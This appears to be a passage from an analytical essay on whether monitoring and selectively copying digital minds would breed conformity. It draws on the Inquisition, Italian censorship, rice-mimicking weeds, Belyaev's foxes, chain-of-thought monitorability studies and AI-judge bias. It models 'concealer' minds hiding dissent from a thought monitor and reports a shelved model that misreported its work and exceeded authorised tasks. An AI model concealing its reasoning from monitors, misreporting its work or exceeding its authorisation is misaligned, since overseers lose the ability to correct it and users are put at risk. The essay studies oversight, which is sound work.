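| 1540–1609 | 48% | 53% |
| 1610–1679 | 41% | 56% |
| 1680–1749 | 29% | 62% |

The first and last rows give Blasutto and de la Croix's results, and the middle two come from applying the equation to a starting share of 51.5%, which rounds to 52%. If censorship had cut the ratio by 18% each time without the squaring, the non-conformist share would have fallen to about 37% instead of 29%.

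Blasutto and de la Croix measured scholars' output by the logarithm of their publication counts, and estimated that the average would have been 43% higher without censorship. On that scale, a 43% increase would take a scholar from 27 publications to about 110. They attribute about half of the loss to talent moving into compliant work, and the rest to the missing books. Italy's falling income had a much smaller effect. They calculate that if income had stayed level, average output would have been 12% higher on the same scale.

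Michelangelo Ricci, a competent Roman mathematician, gave up mathematics and became an authority on canon law. It isn't certain that censorship was the reason. But a man like Ricci would have counted as a success in his new field, and nobody would have known what mathematics he might have done.

The main weakness of the estimate is that nobody can observe how many authors were non-conformist. Blasutto and de la Croix observed which authors the Church had censored and used the model to infer how many other non-conformists there were. If the Church censored about 9% of all authors and 18% of non-conformist ones, about half of all authors were non-conformist. If it censored 30% of non-conformist authors instead, their share of all authors would be only 30%. The researchers estimated the censorship rate for non-conformists partly from how the proportion of censored authors changed over time,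 and they acknowledge that a change in Church policy might also have contributed to that pattern.

Two checks give the model some support. It matched the difference in output between censored and uncensored authors fairly well, even though the researchers hadn't used this difference to estimate the model. It also came close to the British figures when they set censorship to zero, but they had first adjusted Britain's starting level of knowledge to match British output in one period.

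The researchers add self-censorship to the model only in a separate test. In the main version, authors and printers move to compliant work because the non-conformist work they could produce has become worse, not because they are afraid. An overseer of digital minds could cause the same shift by deleting what flagged workers had written.

This would also break one of the assumptions behind the growth formula. Curious chemists probably do better work when they can read other curious chemists' notes. As their lineage shrank and the overseer deleted more of its notes, each remaining member would become less productive. The company would then have a business reason to make even fewer copies. The 1.5% productivity lead that would once have kept the lineage going might disappear.

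### How far the human cases apply to copies

Fear could pass between generations in Spain because people remembered the trials and taught their children to be careful. A digital worker restored from an old saved version has no such memory, so fear could spread this way only if the company copied experienced workers.

The Inquisition announced its sentences in large public ceremonies, because fear depends on people hearing about the punishment. A company could keep all its flags secret and still use them to decide whom to copy. That might spare its workers much of the fear, but it would make the selection harder to notice or object to.

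The damage to trust may not carry over, because the Inquisition depended on informers and a program that reads thoughts doesn't. Workers wouldn't have to worry about colleagues reporting them, although they might still become wary of conversations that could put dangerous ideas in their heads. If the company also asked workers to report one another's odd remarks, the situation would be much closer to the Spanish case.

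In both Spain and Italy, part of the change probably came from people choosing what to study and publish. A digital worker may have little choice, since its owner decides what it learns and which projects it gets. The owner might respond to flags by giving every lineage safer work, so that even curious workers would produce conventional chemistry. Someone who looked only at their results could easily mistake the effect of safer assignments for a change in the minds.

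People could also escape persecution by leaving. Galton thought England had gained greatly from the Huguenots, Protestants who fled France. *Expecting the Spanish Inquisition* (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021) cites research finding that Huguenot refugees boosted growth in Prussia. A digital mind can't leave unless someone else is allowed to run it. But if its owner sold the curious version to a rival, that lineage could grow there while disappearing from the first company.

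A company can also keep a saved file of a version it no longer copies. It could restart its curious lineage from that one file decades later, whereas nobody could bring back the people the Inquisition burned. The restored version would be exactly as it was when saved, without anything its copies had learned since.

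## Would the surviving minds be conformist or only appear so?

When a company copies minds with clean records, the survivors might really be conformist, or they might have other thoughts that the monitor never catches. The Inquisition's judges knew of a similar problem, because they tried people who professed Catholicism and secretly practised Judaism. Which kind of mind becomes more common depends on how common each was at the start and how closely the monitor's test matches what the company wants. Present AI models seem to be bad at deliberately controlling their reasoning, but training can still make that reasoning less informative.

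### Four ways to keep a clean record

The chemical company might have four workers whose thoughts it has never flagged. The conformist follows the manual on every subject and has nothing to hide. The avoider doesn't think about poisons and explosives, which the monitor looks for, but thinks freely about everything else. The unreadable worker may think anything, but in a form the monitor can't interpret or in a part of its computation the monitor doesn't read. The concealer disagrees with the company and keeps its disagreement out of the thoughts the monitor reads.

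Only the conformist fits the prediction that flags make thinking more conformist. A workforce of avoiders would keep most of its curiosity, and a company worried about weapons might be happy with that. But a chemist that never thinks about poisons may not notice that it has made one. Unreadable workers could be as varied as the original workforce or all alike, and the company couldn't tell which from their thoughts. Concealers would preserve dissent, but their colleagues would never hear the objections and so couldn't test them.

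Of the four kinds, only the concealer is hiding anything. An unreadable worker may not even know the monitor exists. The kinds can overlap, since a worker might conform completely in its views on chemistry but conceal what it thinks of its manager.

### What a company can infer from a clean record

Bayes' rule shows how a filter changes the mixture:

P(kind | clean record) = P(clean record | kind) × P(kind) / P(clean record)

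A kind's share of the minds with clean records is its earlier share multiplied by its chance of a clean record, divided by the average chance for all minds. If the company copies every worker with a clean record equally often and copies no others, the kind will have the same share of the next generation, and the same calculation will apply the following quarter.

The starting shares and chances in this table are assumptions. The chances for openly curious and conformist workers are close to those from the million-thought record.

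| Kind of mind | Starting share | Chance of a clean record | Share after 1 generation | Share after 10 | Share after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly curious | 50% | 40% | 30.7% | 0.03% | effectively zero |
| Conformist | 45% | 90% | 62.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Avoider | 4% | 93% | 5.7% | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Unreadable | 0.9% | 96% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 27.2% |
| Concealer | 0.1% | 99% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 65.6% |

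Concealers do best here because they watch their own thoughts for anything that might look bad. Conformists see no need to do this, so the monitor sometimes flags them by mistake. For the first ten generations this has little effect, and the company gets the conformist workforce it might expect. After 100 generations, about two thirds of its workers are concealers. Over the same period, the share of workers flagged each quarter falls from 35% to about 2%, which the company would probably take as a sign that its oversight was working.

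The starting shares matter as much as the monitor's mistakes. If only one worker in a million had been a concealer, concealers would make up about 0.2% of the workforce after 100 generations, and unreadable workers about 79%. If there were no concealers at the start and copying were exact, none would ever appear. If all four kinds had the same chance of a clean record, the filter would remove the openly curious workers and leave the others in their original proportions, so nine out of ten survivors would be conformists.

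Milder oversight makes a takeover by concealers much less likely. Suppose the monitor flags 0.5% of conformists and 0.1% of concealers in a generation, and there is one concealer for every thousand conformists. The concealers would need about 1,700 generations to match the conformists in number, which is more than 400 years of quarterly copying. Concealment probably also takes effort. At these rates, a concealer that was 0.4% less productive than a conformist would lose its advantage, whereas at the rates in the table, concealers could be up to 9% less productive and still increase their share of the population.

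### Weeds that look like rice and foxes that like people

Selection can produce a convincing disguise without anyone intending it. Barnyard grass is a weed that usually sprawls along the ground and often has red stems. *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that a green-stemmed form that grows upright like rice arose in China's Yangtze River region about 1,000 years ago. Rice farmers in Asia traditionally weeded by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. Over hundreds of generations, the plants they mistook for rice survived to reproduce.

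*Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, by the head of the laboratory that studied the weed, describes how the team compared the two forms. In 2017 they grew more than 800 samples from China in the same experimental paddy, with three plantings of each, and recorded how they looked. They repeated the work the next year with about 250 of the samples. Growing them side by side helps separate inherited differences from the effects of local soil and water.

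The farmers wanted less barnyard grass, but their weeding selected for barnyard grass they couldn't recognise. The advantage of looking like rice may depend on the method of weeding. The mimic has never become widespread in the main US rice-growing region, although ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed there. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that this is because American farms use machines, which makes looking like rice less of an advantage.

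A breeding experiment with foxes turned out very differently. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes how the Russian geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. He wanted to know whether selecting only for tameness would also produce other features of domestic animals, such as floppy ears. Every month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter tested it by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenters gave each pup a final grade at seven or eight months. In later years they typically let no more than 4% or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. They didn't train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any increase in tameness would come from breeding.

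In the sixth generation the team had to add a new top grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. These foxes made up 2% of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. By Trut's figures, they were 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% of the population after 30 to 35 generations.

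The selected foxes seem to have become less afraid, rather than staying frightened and only ceasing to bite, as a concealer would. After 12 generations, their resting levels of corticosteroids, hormones involved in stress, were slightly more than half those of a control group, and by 28 to 30 generations they had halved again. Their pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later instead of six. These measurements are good evidence of reduced fear because the experimenters hadn't selected for either of them.

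*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) argues that people have overstated what the experiment shows. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that breeders had kept on Prince Edward Island, Canada, since the late 1800s, and photographs from the 1920s show some of them being friendly toward people. Selection could work quickly because tame foxes already existed. The Canadian foxes also had white patches and sometimes floppy ears, so selection for tameness in Russia can't have created those traits.

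Researchers still disagree about the other traits. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of the critics' points about the foxes' origins but considers their criteria for a domestication trait too strict. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* notes that such traits also appeared in a line of Russian foxes bred for aggression, which suggests that life in cages contributed to them. According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, Trut disputes the criticism but accepts that some of the fur-farm foxes, under 10%, were not very fearful or aggressive.

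Lord and colleagues don't deny that the selected foxes inherited a different temperament. Their history of the foxes fits the calculation with the four kinds of mind, in which selection multiplies the kinds already present. Belyaev started with some fairly calm foxes, and the rice farmers presumably had a few weeds that happened to grow upright.

The main difference between the two cases is how closely the test matched the trait people wanted. Belyaev wanted foxes that were friendly to people, and his team tested how they behaved when a person tried to touch them. The farmers wanted plants that would produce rice, but judged them by colour and posture.

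How much selection raises real conformity depends on how well the overseer's test measures it. Suppose each saved version has a fixed score, scores follow a bell curve, and the company stops copying the lower-scoring half. The average score then rises by about 0.8 standard deviations. If the correlation between the score and real conformity is 0.9, average conformity rises by about 0.72 standard deviations, but if it is 0.2, the rise is only about 0.16. Even a good test becomes less useful as the company keeps applying it. After one round, the correlation of 0.9 drops to about 0.78, because the remaining versions have more similar scores and more of the differences in their conformity come from things the test doesn't measure.

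Reading a digital mind's thoughts is more like testing foxes than like weeding only if the monitor's record reflects what the mind is thinking. If the record can look innocent whatever the mind is thinking, the overseer is selecting for appearance, as when weeding by colour. A digital mind may also understand what the test is for and might be able to adjust whatever its overseer measures, whereas a fox would have had trouble lowering its stress hormones to please an experimenter.

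### Why hidden dissent can surface suddenly

People sometimes misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that it can make an unpopular government look secure. Each dissenter sees only what others say in public, so none knows how many others agree, and the government may not know either. Kuran uses this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

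In his account, people differ in how much open opposition they need to see before they join it, so a small change can have a large effect. Suppose ten workers all privately object to a project. One is willing to object alone, two will object after hearing two objections, and the other seven need to hear three, four, and so on up to nine. The first worker objects and nobody follows. But if one of the two workers who needed two objections becomes willing to speak after one, it joins the first. The next worker then has the two objections it needs, and eventually all ten object, although a survey of their private opinions would have shown no change.

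Copying could make this more abrupt. Copies of one saved version all start out needing to see the same number of others object before they will object themselves. If that number is five, a workforce of 2,000 concealers could stay silent for years, then all object once experience has made five of them a little bolder. A more varied workforce would probably give some warning, because its boldest members would speak up first.

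Kuran also thinks that hidden opinions can eventually die out, because people who never hear an argument in public are less likely to come to believe it. Workers restored from a saved version would lose fewer opinions this way, since each reset would bring back any opinion that version already held.

The dissenters Kuran describes can falsify their preferences because nobody can read their minds. To do the same, a digital mind whose thoughts are monitored would have to control those thoughts, or at least the part of them that the monitor sees.

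### Can AI models control the reasoning they show?

The chains of thought of present AI models provide some evidence about this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test with over 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The 13 models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often included statements that they were failing to comply, but they continued to fail.

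Larger models had somewhat more control, at least in the two model families that the researchers compared. But models had less control when they reasoned for longer, and one model's score fell more than tenfold during further training. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised their scores only slightly.

This suggests that few of today's models could deliberately conceal their thoughts. But OpenAI points out that obeying a user's instruction about lowercase letters is only a rough proxy for whether a model with bad aims could hide them. The company also doesn't know why control is so poor, or whether it will stay that way. The models also differed in how much control they had. If those differences carried over to hiding thoughts and passed from one version to the next, selecting for clean records could favour the models with the most control.

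A model can become unreadable even when control is poor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why chains of thought are often informative at present. On hard problems, models built in the usual way have to write out intermediate steps, because the text serves as their working memory. On easier problems, they often do so without needing to. The researchers, from several AI companies and safety organisations, call this fragile because ordinary changes in how developers build models could end it.

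Some of those changes put direct pressure on the reasoning. A developer might reward a model for shorter or inoffensive reasoning, which might make the text a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Developers can also apply such rewards by accident, as OpenAI did when it graded some chains of thought during training. Korbak and colleagues don't think these rewards are always a bad idea, since they might also teach models to reason more safely.

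Pressure can also reach the reasoning indirectly. The same parts of a model usually produce both its reasoning and its answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning as well. If the people who rate answers can see the reasoning, it may also influence their ratings. Korbak and colleagues describe a kind of "evolutionary pressure" across training runs. Developers read the reasoning to find out how a model is exploiting flaws in its training tasks, and then fix those flaws. As in the hand-weeding of rice, they remove what they can see, so the flaws most likely to remain are the ones that models exploit without mentioning them.

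Models could become unreadable without any such pressure. Training that rewards only correct final answers does little to keep a model's reasoning in ordinary English, and some new designs let models do more of their reasoning without words. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers measure how readable each version is and consider going back to an earlier version if a later one is harder to read. This would select for readable minds, which could offset the advantage that flags give to unreadable ones.

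### Can developers train models to stay readable?

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) both report that a model's reasoning can stop revealing what the model is doing even when nobody rewards or penalises the reasoning itself. Both teams were able to reverse much of the damage.

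Anwar and colleagues trained small models on coding and mathematics tasks that contained deliberate loopholes. They added a reward for when a model's reasoning made its answer easier to predict than reasoning from its other attempts at the same problem. With this reward, a monitor remained good at detecting when the model used a loophole. In two of the three main sets of tasks, the model stopped using the loophole or never started, and in the third it used the loophole less.

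The researchers also had another AI model give the reasoning two scores from 0 to 4, one for how easily a person could follow it and one for how fully it explained the answer. On the coding tasks, the score for full explanation was 0.8 after ordinary training and 2.6 after training with both a monitor's reward and the new one. The score for being easy to follow was close to 4 in both cases. An overseer who judged a mind by how easy its thoughts were to follow could therefore miss that they left out most of the explanation for its answers.

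A mind might learn to game such a reward, for instance by repeating its answer throughout its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by explaining to a larger model how the reward worked. The model copied its answers more often, but deliberately exploited the reward in only about 1% of its attempts. The researchers warn that gaming is still possible in theory, and that their method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

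Yan and Hewitt studied what happens when the reward is wrong. In one task, they asked models to stay within a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. The models learned to write too much, but their reasoning was still mostly about how to stay within the limit. The researchers then had another AI model infer from the results what the reward favoured. They retrained the original model with this description included in half of its practice attempts, so that it would learn to mention the real goal in its reasoning. Across three models and three tasks, the share of bad behaviour that a monitor caught rose from 18% to 85% on average.

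This also led to more false alarms, including some about models that the researchers had trained with the correct reward. The increase was largest in a task where models compared two answers that people had liked equally. The correct reward favoured a tie, and models that had learned to say so in their reasoning looked suspicious to the monitor. If the same thing happened at the chemical company, a worker trained to explain itself fully would get more flags than an equally honest one that left things out, so the company would copy it less.

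## Do today's AI systems become more alike when they are selected for approval?

Today's AI models, even those built by different companies, often give similar answers to questions that have many good answers. Training on what people approve of probably causes part of this similarity, because raters tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. But researchers disagree about how similar the models are, and shared data may explain much of the similarity. Nobody seems to have tested whether inspecting models' reasoning makes them more alike.

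### How developers shape and choose models

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This base model can continue almost any kind of writing but is poor at following instructions. The developer then trains it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually comes next. People or other AI models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Often the developer also trains a reward model to predict the raters' preferences, which can score far more answers than people could read.

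These steps change a single model, and selection between versions happens only when the developer chooses which one to release and run in many copies. But preference training often selects on a smaller scale, among several answers the model writes to the same question. Training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, which changes the model without replacing it.

### Do different models give the same answers?

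In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used 100 open-ended questions that real users had asked a chatbot. In the main analysis, 25 models each answered every question 50 times, at settings that allowed a lot of randomness. The researchers measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means. A score near 1 means that two texts are almost the same. For 79% of the model-question pairs, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

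Switching to another model didn't add much variety. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for an advertisement for phone cases. If the chemical company hired digital workers from 25 suppliers like these, the workers might think much more alike than the number of suppliers suggested.

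Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison with unrelated questions makes the similarity look more impressive than it is. Two answers to the same question share a subject and usually a format, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas have nothing in common. The critics looked at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8.

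In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even at a setting meant to increase variety. That is two or three times as many, so some similarity remains after the correction. Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a 2026 paper that responds to this debate, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. Two models score 0 if their answers to the same question differ as much as answers to unrelated questions, and 1 if they differ no more than two answers from the same model. For example, if the average similarity were 0.86 within a model, 0.76 between models and 0.11 between unrelated answers, which are close to the figures in *Artificial Hivemind*, the score would be (0.76 − 0.11)/(0.86 − 0.11), or about 0.87. Switching models would then add only about 13% as much variety as switching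 questions.

The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. When Jiang and colleagues asked AI models for a metaphor about time, they saw two main groups of answers, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label what each answer compared time to. In 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% weaving. The remaining answers included many rare comparisons.

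So the second group was mostly an illusion, but that hardly makes the models look more original. More importantly, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tried, so judging the models by this example alone would lead us to overestimate how alike they are.

Perhaps people would mostly say "river" too, since the comparison is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Neither team had human answers to check against. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

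According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett gave people and models standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. But the result may depend on which people take part. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) accepts that AI makes writing more uniform and says that studies differ mainly in which people they use for comparison. People who all follow a researcher's instructions may write more alike than people writing for their own reasons.

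### Raters prefer what sounds typical

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for the similarity. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may score a typical answer above an unusual one of equal quality. To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, and raters had judged them equally correct. They then used two base models to estimate how typical each answer was, since a base model gives higher probabilities to kinds of text that were common in its training data.

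On average, raters found the more typical answer more helpful, whichever base model was used. This is fairly good evidence that raters favour familiar answers. However, two equally correct answers may differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable, so some of the apparent preference for typical answers could be a preference for answers that are easy to use.

The researchers then worked out what this taste would do to a model. If several answers are equally good, preference training changes their probabilities as follows:

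P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the weight raters give to typicality, and β is how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If raters prefer typical answers at all, γ is greater than 1, and the model gives common answers more often and rare ones less often.

Suppose a base model knows five equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and training cubes the ratio between any two jokes. After training, the model tells the most common joke 67% of the time and the rarest about 0.13%. This is much as the model of Italian publishing squared the ratio between two kinds of book.

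If the developer put the trained model through another round of the same training, the most common joke would reach 93%. In 2023, researchers raised a related worry called "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer kinds of content. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers could avoid this by adding the artificial text to human writing instead of replacing the human writing.

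Raters' preference for the typical resembles the penalty that grant reviewers gave to very novel proposals, but it can put an unusual idea at a disadvantage even when nobody finds the idea alarming or bad. Raters only have to like it slightly less than a familiar one. If overseers of digital minds shared this preference, a curious lineage might get fewer copies even if a monitor never flagged it.

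### Has the variety gone, or is it only hidden?

In the joke example, training made the rare jokes much rarer but didn't erase any. Zhang and colleagues tried to bring rare answers back by asking for five jokes instead of one, with the probability of each. They call this verbalized sampling, and it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by their embedding measure. The larger models they compared gained more than the smaller ones.

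They also followed one family of models through its training. The base model scored 45.4% for the diversity of its poems. With ordinary requests for a poem, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. With verbalized sampling, the model still scored about 30% after preference training, two thirds of the original. So training had suppressed much of the variety without destroying it, although verbalized sampling didn't recover the last third.

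Mentioning probabilities in the request may not matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or somewhat worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 92.8% for coverage, a measure of how many of the possible answers appeared, while the prompt that Zhang and colleagues proposed scored 77.6%. In Zhang and colleagues' own study, a plain list also produced most of the improvement. People rated pairs of jokes from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar, and the jokes scored 1.83 with separate requests, 2.93 with a list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling.

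Embeddings can also make a change of wording look like a change of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new phrasings of their request for metaphors, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five increased the measured diversity. With the most effective phrasings, the most common idea's share of the answers the researchers could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to at most 4.0, and this increase could easily have been due to chance.

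If the chemical company's cautious workers were like these models, a manager might get some unusual hypotheses by asking for ten instead of one. This would be much easier than restoring a curious lineage from a saved file. But it would work only if the cautious workers could still think of such hypotheses, and a monitor might flag the ones they produced on request.

### AI judges prefer models like themselves

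Developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models, partly because people can't read enough answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are usually right:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

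Suppose two models each get 90% of questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the questions. If the actual figure is 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models to thousands of difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

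In one case, a judge from the Qwen family estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a much larger Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. The researchers found the same preference for similar models outside the judge's own family.

This bias could select minds for thinking like their overseer even if the overseer never found a thought alarming. Suppose the company has two lineages that each get 80% of their answers right. An AI judge approves every correct answer and every mistake it would have made itself. It would have made three quarters of the first lineage's mistakes and one quarter of the second's, so it approves 95% of the first lineage's answers and 85% of the second's. If the company makes copies in proportion to approved answers, the second lineage falls from half of the workforce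 to about 25% in ten generations. The workers are no more accurate than before, but the judge misses more of their mistakes.

The experiment measured judgments of correctness, so it doesn't show that an AI monitor would flag unfamiliar thoughts as dangerous. It also doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. The researchers say that proving this would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

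Jiang and colleagues found a different weakness in automated judges. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare each of 500 pairs of answers. Reward models and AI judges matched people's average ratings less closely when people thought the answers were about equally good, or when the raters disagreed. A reward model might therefore consistently prefer one of two answers that people like equally, and training on its scores would make the other answer rarer.

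Models may also be becoming more similar. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the overlap that their accuracy would produce by chance. As models become more capable, an overseer might therefore share more blind spots with the minds it oversees, even if different companies built them.

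AI judges and teachers may be less useful when they resemble the models they judge or teach. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, with bigger gains on tasks where the two models had originally made different mistakes. If a company selected workers for agreeing with their overseer, the workers and the overseer might therefore learn less from each other.

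### Other reasons models might be alike

None of these studies isolates the effect of overseeing thoughts. None of the researchers chose, rewarded or penalised models for what their reasoning contained and then checked whether the models' successors had become more alike. Even the effect of selecting for approval is hard to separate from other influences.

Models may also be alike because many learn from the same public text and some learn from text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest that both could explain why different companies' models use the same phrases, but they leave the cause open because companies keep many details of their training secret. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* adds that models have similar designs and the same basic task of predicting the next word. If all 25 suppliers taught their workers from the same library, the workers might think alike before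 anyone had rated or flagged them.

The poem scores also suggest a cause other than preferences. Diversity fell by 24.6 percentage points during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned to imitate examples, and by another 10 during preference training. So about 70% of the loss occurred before preference training began. People may have chosen those examples because they approved of them, but choosing examples is a different process from ranking the model's own answers.

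*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tests the effect of data more directly. It studies Olmo 3, an unusually open family of models whose developers publish both the training data and the versions saved after each stage. Two branches went through the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning (which rewards successful answers). They were trained on different data and lost different amounts of diversity. So knowing that a developer used preference training isn't enough to predict how uniform its model will be.

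The same study found that the loss of variety comes from changes to the model itself, not from writing a chain of thought before answering. A developer therefore couldn't expect to restore the variety just by having the model answer without written reasoning. This is compatible with the partial success of verbalized sampling, because a changed model may still be able to produce unusual answers that it now rarely gives.

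### A version that OpenAI decided not to copy

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new release date.

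This is selection between whole versions, and it is much more abrupt than the slow decline in the two-lineage example. OpenAI's single decision kept GPT-6.1 Astra from getting any public copies, only a few weeks after the company released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The case supports the premise that a developer will make fewer copies of a version because of test results.

The OpenAI case doesn't support the premise that curious minds would be the ones selected against. The published reasons concern what the model did and how it described its work, and OpenAI wasn't punishing it for unusual ideas. There is also no sign that the tests mistook something harmless for deception. A company that copied a model despite such results could put its users at risk.

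The rejected version had at least one trait OpenAI wanted. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says the model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described safety as a trade-off. A model that keeps trying to get past obstacles may be more useful, but the same persistence may lead it to try to get past the limits a user has set.

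Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company plans to find out what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. Further training might remove the model's deception while keeping its persistence, which isn't possible when whole versions are only copied or rejected.

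## Would the value of unusual minds outweigh the cost of being flagged?

The strongest reason to doubt that flags would make a population conformist is that whoever pays for copies of a digital mind wants useful work from them. If the chemical company already has 2,000 workers who follow the manual, one more may add little, while a colleague who suspects that the manual is wrong could be worth a great deal. A curious lineage might therefore shrink only until its members were rare enough for their value to outweigh the cost of their flags. Experiments with software agents also suggest that developers do better if they keep some versions that aren't currently the best. The main weakness of this argument is that the buyer of a copy usually gets only part of the value of its original ideas but pays the full cost of its flags.

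### When rare minds are worth more

In biology, negative frequency dependence means that members of a type do worse as the type becomes more common. Christie and McNickle (2023) argue in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* that it is central to maintaining diversity, because it lets rare types increase and keeps common types from driving out the rest.

The growth formula can include this effect. Suppose the curious lineage makes up a share q of the workforce and is more productive than the cautious lineage by a(1 − q). Its lead is close to a when it is very rare and falls to zero as it takes over, perhaps because the first few curious chemists test the best odd hypotheses and later ones mostly repeat them. With flag rates of 2% and 0.5%, the curious lineage needs a lead of about 1.53% to keep pace, so its share settles where

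a(1 − q) = 1.53%

With the million-thought record, which gave flag rates of 63% and 9.5%, the lead it needs is about 146%.

| Lead when very rare (a) | Curious share with flag rates of 2% and 0.5% | Curious share with flag rates of 63% and 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 2% | 23% | none |
| 5% | 69% | none |
| 200% | 99% | 27% |

If a is 1%, the curious lineage's lead is never large enough, so the lineage disappears, though more slowly than it would with no lead. If a is 2%, it survives but takes a long time to reach its final share. If it started as half of the workforce, it would still make up about 40% after 100 generations, instead of 18%.

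Cautious workers would probably also become more valuable when they were rare, since someone has to do the routine work. Suppose the curious lineage's lead is a(1 − 2q), where q is its share of the workforce, so the lead becomes a disadvantage when that share passes half. Without flags, each lineage would settle at half. With the milder flag rates, the curious share would settle at about 35% if a is 5% and about 12% if a is 2%. So being more valuable when rare could keep the curious lineage from disappearing but still leave it much smaller than it would be without flags.

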